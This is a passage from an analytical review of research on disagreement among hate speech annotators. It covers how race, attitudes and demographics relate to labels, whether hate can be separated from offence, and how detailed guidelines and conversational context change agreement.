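If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, these figures mean that a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher offensiveness rating than a randomly chosen white participant about 58% of the time. Of any two participants, the one with more racist beliefs would give the lower rating about 67% of the time. Both percentages would be 50% if race and racist beliefs were unrelated to the ratings.

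Sap and colleagues report that participants with more racist beliefs, like conservatives, were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, so they did not simply give low ratings to everything. This fits a difference in attitudes, but careless participants would also underrate offensive posts and overrate harmless ones. Their answers to the belief questionnaire would tend towards the middle too, which could create a correlation. The study included three attention checks, so carelessness probably does not explain correlations as large as these.

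The choice of posts may have strengthened the correlations. The scale of racist beliefs partly measures denial of racial inequality, and one of the five anti-Black posts claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. The correlations are still evidence that beliefs affect labels, but they might be weaker for posts that don't state a belief the scale measures.

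The second study was closer to ordinary dataset building, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six annotators per post. It measured each attitude with a single question. Racist beliefs again predicted lower ratings of anti-Black posts, with regression coefficients of −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism. Race, gender and politics are not among the significant or nearly significant results for these posts. The effects of attitudes look modest partly because one question measures a belief less reliably than several do, and partly because the first study averaged each person's ratings over five posts.

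In *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language*, Larimore and colleagues (2021) collected ratings of 5,188 tweets from 291 annotators. White and non-White annotators differed significantly in their ratings of tweets about particular racially charged topics, such as police brutality. Averaging over all tweets would have hidden much of this difference.

Annotators' beliefs about the targeted group also predict their labels. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues asked 857 American adults to rate a typical member of eight groups, including women, Muslims and communists, on traits such as intelligence and friendliness. The participants then labelled 56 posts mentioning those groups, all of which expert annotators had earlier disagreed about. Each additional point in a group's competence rating, on an eight-point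 scale, was associated with 3% more hate labels on posts about that group, which would amount to a difference of about 23% between the ends of the scale. Ratings of the group's warmth had no significant effect.

All 857 annotators had passed a check that they understood the definition, which concerned attacks on a group's dignity and did not mention competence. An annotator who excuses an attack because they think its targets are unintelligent seems to be letting an irrelevant prejudice affect how they apply that definition, and is probably not applying a different but equally defensible standard.

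### Attitudes towards women

The evidence on sexism is less consistent. For *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues had 43 British crowdworkers relabel 1,600 texts from two datasets, with up to 23 labels per text. The crowdworkers also answered questionnaires on right-wing authoritarianism (roughly, cultural conservatism and traditionalism), social dominance orientation (approval of hierarchies between groups) and hostile neosexism (opposition to women's demands and to policies that improve their status).

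Annotators with high authoritarianism scores had about 14 times the odds of calling a text sexist, compared with those with moderate scores. Annotators with high scores for social dominance or neosexism had only about a fifth of the odds. Men seemed more likely than women to call texts sexist, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Neosexism predicts labels in the direction one would expect, and authoritarianism predicts them in the opposite direction. To explain the authoritarianism result, Jiang and colleagues point to earlier research that links authoritarianism to benevolent sexism, a set of attitudes that sound favourable to women but confine them to traditional roles. Someone who believes that men should protect women may well object to crude remarks about them.

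The estimates are very uncertain, however. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio for high authoritarianism runs from about 2 to about 90. Annotators with *very* high scores did not differ significantly from moderates, which is surprising if authoritarianism is the cause. Agreement between annotators was also close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02. With only 43 annotators, a few who had unusual standards or paid little attention could have produced much of the pattern.

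The pilot for this project, reported in *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* (Abercrombie, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), had a similar result. In it, 41 crowdworkers labeled 400 texts of the same kind. Neither authoritarianism nor social dominance significantly predicted how often they chose "sexist". Social dominance correlated positively with choosing "sexist" (0.42, p = 0.14), whereas its effect in the larger study was negative.

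Ethnicity was the only significant predictor in the pilot, with white annotators labelling more texts as sexist (a correlation of 0.51, p = 0.02). But Abercrombie and colleagues tested seven characteristics. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 30% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level.

### Age and personality

Groups can also differ in how much their members' answers vary. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) asked 170 people to rate one hateful post and one neutral post on 39 statements, for example that the post encourages violence. They reduced these to 13 statements measuring five dimensions of hate speech, then tested whether the statements work the same way in different groups, a property called measurement invariance.

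The test adds one requirement at a time. First, the statements must group into the same dimensions for older and younger people. Second, each statement must reflect its dimension equally strongly in both groups. Third, people with the same underlying view of the post must give the same average answer to each statement, whatever their age. Finally, answers must vary around that average by the same amount in both groups.

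The comparison between the two age groups passed every stage except the last (p = 0.36 for the second, 0.82 for the third and 0.00003 for the fourth). Sang and Stanton conclude that older people express different beliefs about violent content and groundless accusations. But the last stage tests only the scatter of the answers, which would also differ if one group had answered less carefully. The tests do not compare how hateful the two groups found the posts on average.

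Even the difference in scatter is doubtful, because only 27 participants were over 33 and the two standard criteria for choosing between models give conflicting results. AIC favours unequal scatter, while BIC, which penalises complexity more heavily, favours equal scatter. The results for personality also came mostly from the final stage. One exception was that more and less conscientious people answered the statements about violence differently on average, but that result was borderline (p = 0.047) and came from one of many tests.

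### From groups to individuals

If background shapes labels, knowing an annotator's background should help predict them. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this with 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Their basic model learnt each annotator's habits from their own labels. A second version added a component shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, a third version randomly assigned annotators to groups of the same sizes.

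The models did no better with the real groups than with the random ones. Out of 100, they scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 for women's labels, and 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 for men's. None of the differences in the study was statistically significant.

The title refers to the mistake of inferring individuals' behavior from their group's average. The 58% figure from Sap and colleagues' data shows why this is a mistake. A real difference of 0.30 standard deviations can still leave the two groups overlapping so much that race is a poor guide to any one person's rating.

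Annotators in this experiment had given an average of about 22 labels each, and the basic model had already learnt from most of them. Those labels might have contained all the information that gender or age could add. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by also predicting the labels of people whose labels were not in the training data. They trained a language model, Llama 3, on 147,297 ratings of offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations.

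For annotators in the model's training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved its predictions of how they would label new texts, but adding an arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved them far more. For annotators outside the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The gain for known annotators came mainly from people with a unique combination of characteristics. The model could use that combination as a substitute for an ID number, so it learnt how each of those people labelled but little about others like them.

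This fits the evidence from repeated labelling that some disagreement comes from lasting differences between individuals. An annotator's ID number helps predict their labels because annotators have stable habits, but those habits do not follow demographic lines closely. Two sisters of similar age and education, for example, can hold firm, opposing views about what counts as hate, so the absence of a demographic pattern is not evidence that disagreement is noise.

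Orlikowski and colleagues did not test beliefs, which predicted labels better than race did in Sap and colleagues' data. Jiang and colleagues gave language models information about annotators' attitudes as well as their demographics. Short descriptions of annotators raised one trained model's score from 63.8 to 65.8 but lowered another's from 50.3 to 43.4, so it is unclear whether attitudes help predict individual labels in practice.

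Newer work suggests that some earlier group differences came partly from how the data were analysed. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four datasets of harmful language with a method that gives each annotator a personal baseline. Without this baseline, a single strict 60-year-old who rates 50 comments counts as 50 pieces of evidence that 60-year-olds are strict. In the two datasets they analysed in full, with 262 and 1,385 annotators, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own.

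An earlier analysis of one of those datasets had found effects of gender and age. Maurer and colleagues think the personal baselines may explain why these effects disappeared in their own analysis. Their method also pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it cannot show that groups never differ. They did find that hateful words raised older annotators' ratings of offensiveness more than younger annotators' ratings. Such interactions between annotator and text varied considerably across datasets.

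By contrast, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that ethnicity and gender consistently help explain polarised labels for toxicity and hate speech. The two results are compatible, because a group can rate some posts higher than other people do and others lower, yet have the same average. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), for example, people outside the targeted group rated posts about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

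### What a pattern can establish

If groups in a large sample of attentive annotators clearly differ in the expected direction, random error cannot be the whole explanation. But the difference does not show that both groups' labels are valid, because it could also come from a bias shared within a group or from one group knowing more than the other.

One of the anti-Black posts used by Sap and colleagues reads "Where is white history month?" If conservatives call it racist less often than liberals do, some of them may be excusing it because they dislike the people it belittles, although they would condemn a similar post about their own group. Others may not know that the question is a familiar way of mocking Black History Month. Still others may know this and apply the same rule to everyone, but see the post as a complaint about unequal treatment that demeans nobody. All three explanations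 would produce the same correlation with politics, but only the last is a difference in values.

Sap and colleagues call toxicity detection "inherently a subjective task", yet they describe anti-Black posts as under-detected when annotators give them low ratings, which implies that the racism is there whether or not annotators see it. Both claims can be true if some posts have a correct label and others do not, but the correlation between annotators' racist beliefs and their ratings cannot show which posts have one.

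Zeerak Waseem's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016) compared how crowdworkers and feminist and anti-racist activists labelled 6,909 tweets. The crowdworkers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech. The obvious explanation is that the activists knew more about how people use offensive words, and so may have recognised them as harmless in contexts where the crowdworkers did not. But the activists may equally have had a stricter definition of hate speech. Programs trained on the activists' labels performed better, which suggests that those labels were more consistent but does not prove them right.

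The results from *ModelCitizens* are similarly open to more than one reading. If outsiders see more harm than the targeted group does, they may have different values, or they may lack knowledge. For example, an outsider who doesn't know that a group's members use a slur affectionately among themselves will see harm where there is none. Lack of knowledge can also make outsiders miss harm, so the common view that targeted groups recognise hate better is compatible with outsiders seeing either more or less harm than the targets do.

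An experiment could look for bias by changing only the target of a post. Sang and Stanton describe a study by Roussos and Dovidio in which the target of a hateful act was either Black or white. People low in anti-Black prejudice considered the act more of a hate crime, and less protected by free speech, when the target was Black. This difference is bias if attacks on either group should count equally, but many people would argue that the same act does more harm to a group with a history of persecution. Whether the participants were biased therefore depends on whether hate speech is defined by what is said or by the harm it does.

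## Does the claim confuse hate with offence?

In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that researchers who call hate speech detection subjective confuse whether a text expresses sexism, racism or a similar prejudice, which they call an "ism", with whether it offends the reader. They accept that offence legitimately varies between readers, but think the question about prejudice has a right answer, which annotators can get wrong.

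### From stereotypes to a right answer

On this account, offence is moral outrage or disgust, and only the person who feels it knows how strong it is. People take offence most easily over things that matter to them. An American is more likely than a European to take offence when somebody burns the US flag, and neither is mistaken.

Stereotypes belong to a society, not to one reader. Psychologists can catalogue a culture's stereotypes about men and women, and people usually know the stereotypes around them even if they don't believe them. Whether a remark expresses a stereotype therefore depends on the society and period it comes from. Cercas Curry and colleagues hold that a stereotype is what makes a statement hate speech, so they conclude that there is a right answer about whether a statement is hate speech.

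They then need to explain why annotators disagree. Their main explanations are that a stereotype offends some annotators more than others, and that people without the relevant experience often fail to recognise it. They add that people who agree with a statement may avoid calling it sexist, since that would imply they are sexist too.

One of their examples is the claim that "women need to be protected", a "benevolent" stereotype implying that women are weak. Suppose four annotators from the same country answer three questions about it.

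| Annotator | Does it express a stereotype about women? | How offensive is it, from 1 to 5? | Is it sexist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds it patronising | yes | 4 | yes |
| B has heard it too often to care | yes | 2 | no |
| C believes it and thinks it kind | yes | 1 | no |
| D sees only a remark about safety | no | 1 | no |

On this argument, A, B and C agree about the text and differ only in how they feel about it, while D has missed the stereotype. A project that asked only the last question would record three votes to one for "not sexist", although three of the four annotators recognised the stereotype. Cercas Curry and colleagues therefore recommend labelling prejudice and offence separately, and suggest asking annotators whether a text refers to stereotypes about a particular group.

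If the claim does confuse hate with offence, some of the evidence in earlier sections doesn't concern hate speech. In the experiment that compared repeated labelling on four tasks, for example, annotators judged whether tweets were offensive, so the results cannot show that hate speech is subjective. However, lasting differences between annotators explained 29% of the disagreement in the separate hate speech experiment, compared with 19% for offence. The texts and annotators were different, but these figures don't suggest that offence is the more personal judgement.

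### Stereotypes without hate, and hate without stereotypes

A text can refer to a stereotype to attack it, as in "My father thinks women need to be protected, and it drives me mad". An annotator who followed the suggested question literally would mark this as sexist. Asking whether the writer endorses the stereotype would avoid this error, but annotators would then have to judge the writer's attitude, which irony can hide.

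In *Hate Speech Annotation* (2017), Poletto, Stranisci and colleagues in Turin collected 1,828 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma, and labelled hate speech and stereotypes separately. They counted a tweet as hate speech only if it was about one of these groups and could spread, incite, promote or justify violence against it. More than half of the tweets that contained a stereotype were not hate speech. Overall, 16% of the tweets were hateful and 29% contained a stereotype. Since 81% of the hateful tweets contained a stereotype, about 13% of all tweets were hateful and contained one, 16% contained a stereotype but were not hateful, and 3% were hateful without a stereotype.

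The team later extended this dataset. Sanguinetti, Poletto and colleagues state in *An Italian Twitter Corpus of Hate Speech against Immigrants* that a stereotype is not enough to make a tweet hate speech. They also give the example of a tweet demanding no more migrants in Italy, which they label as hateful but free of stereotypes. In *BEEP! Korean Corpus of Online News Comments for Toxic Speech Detection*, Moon, Cho and Lee (2020) likewise found no social bias in about 30% of hateful comments, although they also counted severe insults to individuals as hate.

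Cercas Curry and colleagues could reply that these definitions are too narrow, since the United Nations definition they use covers discriminatory language and, as they read it, subtle stereotyping. But then the dispute is about how to define hate speech. Someone who considers "women need to be protected" sexist but not hateful has not confused hate with offence, and may reserve the word "hate" for hostility. The argument applies better to labels such as "sexist" and "racist" than to hate speech as most projects define it.

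### Does culture supply the answer?

If the right label depends on a culture, annotators can still get it wrong, just as a visitor to Greece can be wrong about whether a gesture is rude there. The label still depends on people's views, but on those of the group rather than the individual.

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) provides some evidence that labels differ between cultures. Five annotators from each of five English-speaking countries labelled every post. On average, the majority labels of two countries matched on 79% of posts. That was 2.62 standard deviations below the average for random groups of annotators, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison does not show that people within a country agree.

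"Culture" could also mean either the stereotypes a society shares or its norms about which remarks are acceptable. A catalogue of stereotypes would help with the first, but it cannot establish which remarks are sexist. If a society's norms of acceptability decided that, "women need to be protected" would stop being sexist wherever most people approved of it. Cercas Curry and colleagues clearly do not want this result, because they warn that some prejudices remain socially acceptable.

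They could appeal to harm instead, since they argue that stereotypes limit people's personal and professional development. Whether stereotypes do this is partly a factual question that researchers could study. But annotators who agreed about the facts might still disagree about how much a well-meant remark has to limit women before it counts as sexist.

People within one society often dispute its norms too. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that norms are fuzzy in borderline cases, which researchers often work on, and that finding the border requires continuing negotiation with the communities concerned. While that negotiation continues, the society has no settled answer. Their argument is therefore most convincing for clear cases, on which most annotators already agree, and weakest for the contested ones that led people to call the task subjective.

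Wang and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of frames of reference, such as laws, cultural norms and moderation guidelines, and say that researchers, annotators and platforms choose which frame to adopt. A court, a social media company and a women's charity in the same city could each apply a different frame to the same post.

### Who is competent to judge?

Cercas Curry and colleagues also draw on standpoint theory, the view that what people can know depends on their social position. They infer that annotators are largely competent only within their own lived experience, however good their training. They recommend involving feminist scholars, activists and other experts throughout a project, or recruiting people with experience of the relevant prejudice. Annotators who lack that experience should be able to say so.

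As evidence, they cite Larimore and colleagues as showing that white annotators were far less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. But the ratings show only that the two groups differed. Calling this a difference in competence assumes that the Black annotators were right, which they may well have been. The reasoning risks being circular. If competent annotators are defined as those who give the right label, and the right label as the one they give, no result could show that a project had chosen the wrong experts.

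A project could avoid the circle by testing knowledge separately. It could ask annotators what a coded phrase means, or which stereotypes are common in their country, and check the answers against a large survey. This would catch D in the example above, but it would not show who is right when a feminist scholar disagrees with a woman who has lived with the same stereotype and believes it. The liberal woman and the moderate woman who labelled *ArMIS* both had experience of living as women, yet they disagreed about a fifth of the tweets.

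Another option is to choose annotators for their experience before seeing any labels, and then check whether they agree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) did this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* for three slurs that some of the people they target have reclaimed and use among themselves with pride or affection. For each slur, six to nine members of the relevant community (LGBTQIA+ people, Black people or women) labelled 100 texts. The team recruited through groups for AI researchers so that annotators would have similar levels of education and knowledge of the field.

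Agreement was low even among annotators who shared an identity. Krippendorff's alpha across all the questions was 0.15 for the slur against gay people, 0.06 for the one against Black people and 0.21 for the one against women. When annotators judged whether a moderation system should report the text if its author belonged to the community, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20.

However, some of this disagreement came from missing context. One tweet used a slur for women and said they wanted "a lemonade moment". One reader thought of Beyoncé, whose 2016 album is called *Lemonade*, while another thought the tweet was nonsense. In other texts, the same slur referred to an actual dog. Annotators had also received no training. Whether a system should report a text is a question about policy, and Cercas Curry and colleagues also separate it from whether the text is hateful. The question closest to whether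 a text is hateful asked if the slur was used in a derogatory way. It had the highest or joint highest agreement for every slur, though only between 0.19 and 0.33.

Cercas Curry and colleagues anticipate much of this. They concede that belonging to the targeted group is "not necessarily sufficient", and they think it is probably impossible to recruit people who would recognise every instance of a prejudice, or even to know what characteristics such people would have. There could still be a right answer, but these problems make it hard for any dataset builder to show that they have found it.

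### The perspectivist reply

Perspectivists assume the opposite. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) treats each hate speech annotation as a valid expression of the annotator's perspective, because interpretation depends on personal, cultural and social background. Khurana and colleagues point out that no notion of hate speech is universally agreed. That alone doesn't refute Cercas Curry and colleagues, who would expect notions of hate to differ between cultures.

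A better reply is that annotator C, who believes that women need protection, may be applying a different concept of sexism. C may think that a remark is sexist only if it is hostile to women or ranks them below men. C's "not sexist" would then be a judgement based on that concept, and not, as in the argument, a report of not being offended or reluctance to admit to sexism. Researchers could not know this without asking C.

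*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) takes a position between the two. Zeerak Talat co-wrote both this paper and *Subjective Isms?*, published within weeks of each other. Fleisig and colleagues agree with perspectivists that some items have no right answer, because reasonable people who fully understand the task can still disagree. But they also treat lived experience as expertise. An annotator whose labels are far from the average may know more than the others about the community concerned, in which case the average may reflect prejudice.

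They also question several perspectivist assumptions. Perspectivist studies often explain disagreement by demographics alone, although people's use of social media and their opinions about toxic content also help predict their labels. More importantly, perspectivists rarely state which disagreements they accept. Annotators could reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". A researcher who accepts every annotation as valid has no grounds for rejecting "cat", or labels that someone chose at random.

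Fleisig and colleagues recommend setting such limits openly and choosing a point on a spectrum from "democratic" to "expert-driven" labelling. Medical questions need people with medical training, whereas all members of a community should have a say in its norms. Hate speech detection seems to involve both kinds of question. Recognising an obscure insult takes knowledge that only some people have, so an expert's label should count for more. Deciding whether a rule against hate should cover benevolent stereotypes sets a norm, and people who have experienced sexism should have an important voice in that decision, but not necessarily the only one.

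### Do people agree more about hate than about offence?

If Cercas Curry and colleagues are right, annotators who label hate and offence separately should agree more about hate and agree well about stereotypes. The Turin researchers' datasets allow a rough check. Akhtar and colleagues used a version of the same scheme for their 1,120 tweets about Brexit.

| Dataset and annotators | Hate speech | Offensiveness | Stereotype |
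|---|---|---|---|
| Poletto and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Sanguinetti and colleagues, experts | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Sanguinetti and colleagues, crowdworkers | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Akhtar and colleagues, Muslim immigrants | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Akhtar and colleagues, control group | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Akhtar and colleagues, all six annotators | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The projects used different agreement coefficients, so only figures within the same row can be compared. Agreement on hate was clearly higher than on offence in three rows and about the same in the other three. The crowdworkers' result is partly an artefact, because Sanguinetti and colleagues kept only workers whose hate speech labels matched the experts' often enough, and did not check their other labels. The experts' figures also include the tweets from the 2017 dataset, so the first two rows are not independent.

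Agreement on stereotypes was lower than on hate in every row, which counts against the proposal to ask about stereotypes instead. Akhtar and colleagues infer that stereotype is the most subjective of their categories, but low agreement cannot establish that. They also note that stereotypes are often implicit, so annotators may have disagreed because implicit stereotypes are hard to spot.

The six annotators of the Brexit tweets can also be compared within and across groups. The figures below are averages of the published scores for each pair of annotators.

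| Label | Pairs in the same group | Pairs from different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Offensiveness | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Stereotype | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The immigrants and the control group disagreed more about hate than about offence. This contradicts the idea that people share a view of hate and differ mainly in how offended they are, unless the control group was less competent. The immigrants agreed with each other more than the control group did, which could mean that they were more competent or that they shared a stricter standard. The two groups hardly differed over stereotypes, as one would expect if everyone in a society knows them, but agreement was poor even within each group. Each group had only three people, so none of these results is strong evidence.

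"Offensiveness" in these datasets also means something different from offence in the argument. Poletto and colleagues asked how hurtful a tweet could be to its target, not whether it upset the annotator. Sap and colleagues came closer when they collected readers' own opinions of how offensive and how racist the same posts were. Annotators' attitudes predicted the racism ratings slightly better than the offensiveness ratings. For the anti-Black posts, for instance, support for free offensive speech had a correlation of −0.39 with ratings of offensiveness and −0.47 with ratings of racism. If a culture determined what is racist and only offence were personal, attitudes should have predicted the offensiveness ratings better.

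Cercas Curry and colleagues could answer that people with such attitudes fail to recognise racism or refuse to admit it. They would find it harder to explain why Black participants rated these posts as more offensive than white participants did, but not as significantly more racist. If experience makes people better at recognising racism, their racism ratings should have been higher too. Only 13% of the participants were Black, so the study may have missed a small difference in those ratings.

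The result that most favours the argument comes from Moon and colleagues' Korean comments, each labelled by three annotators. Agreement (alpha) was 0.767 on whether a comment contained gender bias. It fell to 0.492 when the labels also separated other biases from no bias, almost the same as for a choice between "hate", "offensive" and "none" (0.496). People can evidently agree quite well about some stereotypes. But the gender bias label was closely associated with words such as "she" and "man", so annotators may have relied partly on whether a comment mentioned gender.

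Asking annotators to choose between "hate" and "offensive" does not separate the question of whether a comment is hateful from whether it is offensive, since it can be both. *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024), a study of Amharic tweets, has the same limitation. Five of its 11 annotators labelled each tweet, and all five agreed on 38% of hateful tweets and 31% of offensive ones.

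Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked 56 people three separate questions about each of 20 German tweets: whether it was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was. Those who saw no definition called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 17.6%, so people can distinguish whether a tweet is hate speech from whether a platform should allow it. Yet asking the questions separately did not produce good agreement about hate. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was between 0.18 and 0.29 on all three questions.

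None of these projects compared separate questions with a single combined one. A direct test would ask half of a random sample of annotators only whether a text is sexist, and the other half whether it endorses a stereotype and how much it offends them. If the answers about stereotypes varied as much as the answers about sexism, differences in how offended the annotators felt could not be the main cause of the disagreement.

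## Does the disagreement survive clear instructions, context and discussion?

Researchers can also test the subjectivity claim by changing the task and checking whether annotators still disagree. They can give annotators clearer instructions, show them the conversation around a post, or let them discuss the post with each other. If such a change removes a disagreement, the disagreement was not inherent to the task, provided that the annotators are still judging whether the post is hate speech.

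### Short definitions and detailed guidelines

Ross and colleagues tried the easiest change, adding a definition. In their survey about German tweets, 25 randomly assigned participants saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition.

The definition did not consistently improve agreement, and alpha stayed below 0.3. The share of people who called each tweet hate speech was also strongly correlated between the two groups (0.895). Expertise helped only a little. The six researchers knew the published definitions, but when they had earlier labelled 541 tweets, with two people labelling each tweet, their alpha was 0.38.

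The definition did make people more willing to ban tweets. Those who saw it would have banned 32.6% of them, compared with 17.6% for those who didn't. The group that saw it also gave different answers to the hate speech and ban questions only 18 times out of 500. Ross and colleagues infer that participants partly aligned their opinions with the definition. But the definition was a list of things Twitter forbids, so anyone who thought a tweet matched it had little reason to say Twitter should allow the tweet.

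A rule this short leaves many cases unclear. It forbids attacks on people because of their ethnicity or religion, but does not specify whether "the refugees will live off our money" is an attack or just an unfair generalisation. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether much more detailed instructions would work better.

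Röttger and colleagues distinguish two approaches to labelling. Under descriptive instructions, annotators give their own views, which suits a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful. Under prescriptive instructions, annotators apply one fixed standard, which suits a company that wants a program to enforce its rules. Röttger's team considers neither approach better in general, but argues that a dataset should follow one or the other. The team examined 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse and judged only five to be strongly aligned with either approach.

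The experiment used 200 tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. The majority had labelled half of the tweets hateful and the other half not hateful. Sixty British crowdworkers were randomly assigned to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women, and each group received different instructions for the same tweets.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
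|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | give your own opinion | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | one-sentence definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |

As in the German study, a short definition made no difference. The control group agreed no better than the descriptive group and tended to disagree about the same tweets, so people with little guidance probably fall back on their own views. With detailed guidelines, the share of pairs who disagreed about a tweet fell from 27.5% to 6.3%. The control group labelled the same tweets, so the difference can't be explained by tweets chosen for dividing people looking less divisive the next time. Kappa rose too, which wouldn't have happened if the guidelines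 had simply pushed everyone towards one label, since that would have raised only percentage agreement.

The remaining disagreement is small enough that it could all be annotator error. If each annotator independently mislabelled about 3% of the posts, pairs would disagree on about 6% of them. Röttger and colleagues nevertheless expect some subjectivity to persist, because no guidelines cover every post and annotators' biases can influence their labels even where the guidelines are explicit.

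The guidelines probably also made individual annotators more consistent. People whose standards do not change should agree with themselves at least as often as with others, so annotators with the guidelines should repeat at least about 94% of their labels. Annotators in the 2023 relabelling experiment, who had much shorter instructions, repeated 74.5%. The texts were different, but the gap suggests that the guidelines removed a lot of indecision rather than only overriding firm opinions.

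Annotators in the prescriptive group were also told to judge objectively and disregard their feelings about the posts, while the control group was not. That request may account for some of the improvement, although it seems unlikely to have produced so much agreement without the guidelines.

### Building a definition from parts

Guidelines achieve this by answering questions that a short definition leaves to the annotator. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, list five things that anyone writing a definition should decide:

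- Which groups can be targets? Belgian criminal law protects people who speak a particular language, for example, but Dutch law does not.
- Does it matter whether the group is dominant in society? A definition could exclude attacks on dominant groups, include them, or include only the worst, such as calls for violence.
- Does it matter who is speaking? A definition might exempt someone who reclaims a slur for their own group.
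- What kind of negative reference is required? "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but becomes hate speech only if something, such as a slur, connects the threat to the person's group.
- What consequences must the post be likely to have?

The team can also leave a question open on purpose, for instance to find out which groups the public regards as targets. Khurana and colleagues argue that a clear definition can confine subjectivity to borderline cases, but they do not think any definition can remove it completely, since even courts struggle to interpret hate speech laws consistently.

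In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020) tested an existing definition. They turned the European Union's 2008 rules on incitement into a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the target is a group, or a person attacked as a member of one; whether that group is defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin; and whether the post incites hatred or violence. A post is punishable only if all three answers are yes.

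With these questions, annotators would probably agree on how to label the tweet about "an invasion of soldiers not a migration of refugees", which divided annotators in the 2023 shared task. The EU rules do not cover refugees in general, so the tweet would not be punishable, and annotators would not need to decide whether it is hateful.

The team first tried the questions on 156 invented German posts, because prosecutors would have had to investigate real ones. Public prosecutors, who relied on their training and did not use the questions, agreed closely with each other. Laypeople who had only the text of the law agreed very poorly. Other laypeople, who answered the questions, agreed more with each other and with the prosecutors. The prosecutors all came from one cybercrime centre, so they may have shared its habits as well as knowledge of the law.

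Two laypeople then labelled about 1,000 posts, mostly real, and a lawyer labelled 101 of them. The table gives the lowest and highest kappa among the three pairs of annotators.

| Question | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Does the post target a relevant group? | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| Does it incite violence? | 0.56 to 0.74 |
| Does it incite hatred? | 0.00 to 0.39 |
| Is it punishable? (worked out from the other answers) | 0.33 to 0.43 |

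Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. The figures for inciting hatred are weak evidence for this, because only 14 posts in the whole dataset ended up with that label. If the lawyer's 101 posts were typical, only one or two of them had it, and a single different answer could change kappa greatly. But the pattern is plausible. Under German case law, which the team used to interpret the EU rules, a post incites hatred if it can create or strengthen emotional hostility and the writer intends it to. An annotator therefore has to guess both what the writer intended and how strangers would react. Dividing the definition into steps makes most of the steps easier, but much of the difficulty remains in deciding whether a post incites hatred.

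### Showing annotators the conversation

Instructions cannot help if a post lacks the information needed to judge it. A Reddit user wrote, "Found the short guy!" Annotators who saw only this comment considered it neutral. The user was replying to a man of average height who had told tall people to pay for better seats, and annotators who also saw his comment called the reply hateful.

In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) collected labels for 6,846 Reddit comments. One group of 375 annotators saw the preceding comment, and another group of 299 did not. Both groups chose between "hate", "neutral" and "counter-hate", meaning a challenge to someone else's hate. Each row of the table covers the comments that received one label in context and shows the labels they received without context.

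| Label in context | "Hate" without context | "Counter-hate" without context | "Neutral" without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counter-hate | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

(The paper's text describes these changes in the opposite direction, but each row adds up to 100% and the paper's examples fit the reading given here.)

In context, 28% of the comments were hate, 23% counter-hate and 49% neutral. About 38% of all comments had a different label without context. Annotators without context were worst at recognising counter-hate, missing nearly three quarters of it. For example, they labelled "You're a sick person" as hate, although it was a reply to someone who had told another user to go and watch incest porn.

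Different people labelled each set, so some labels would have changed even without the extra context, and Yu and colleagues had no second context-free group to measure how many. The study also can't show whether context makes people agree more. The team discarded the annotators whom a statistical model rated least competent, one at a time, until alpha reached 0.6, so the level of agreement partly reflects that threshold. But the results do show how annotators could be unanimous and wrong. They might all call "Found the short guy!" neutral because none of them knew what it meant.

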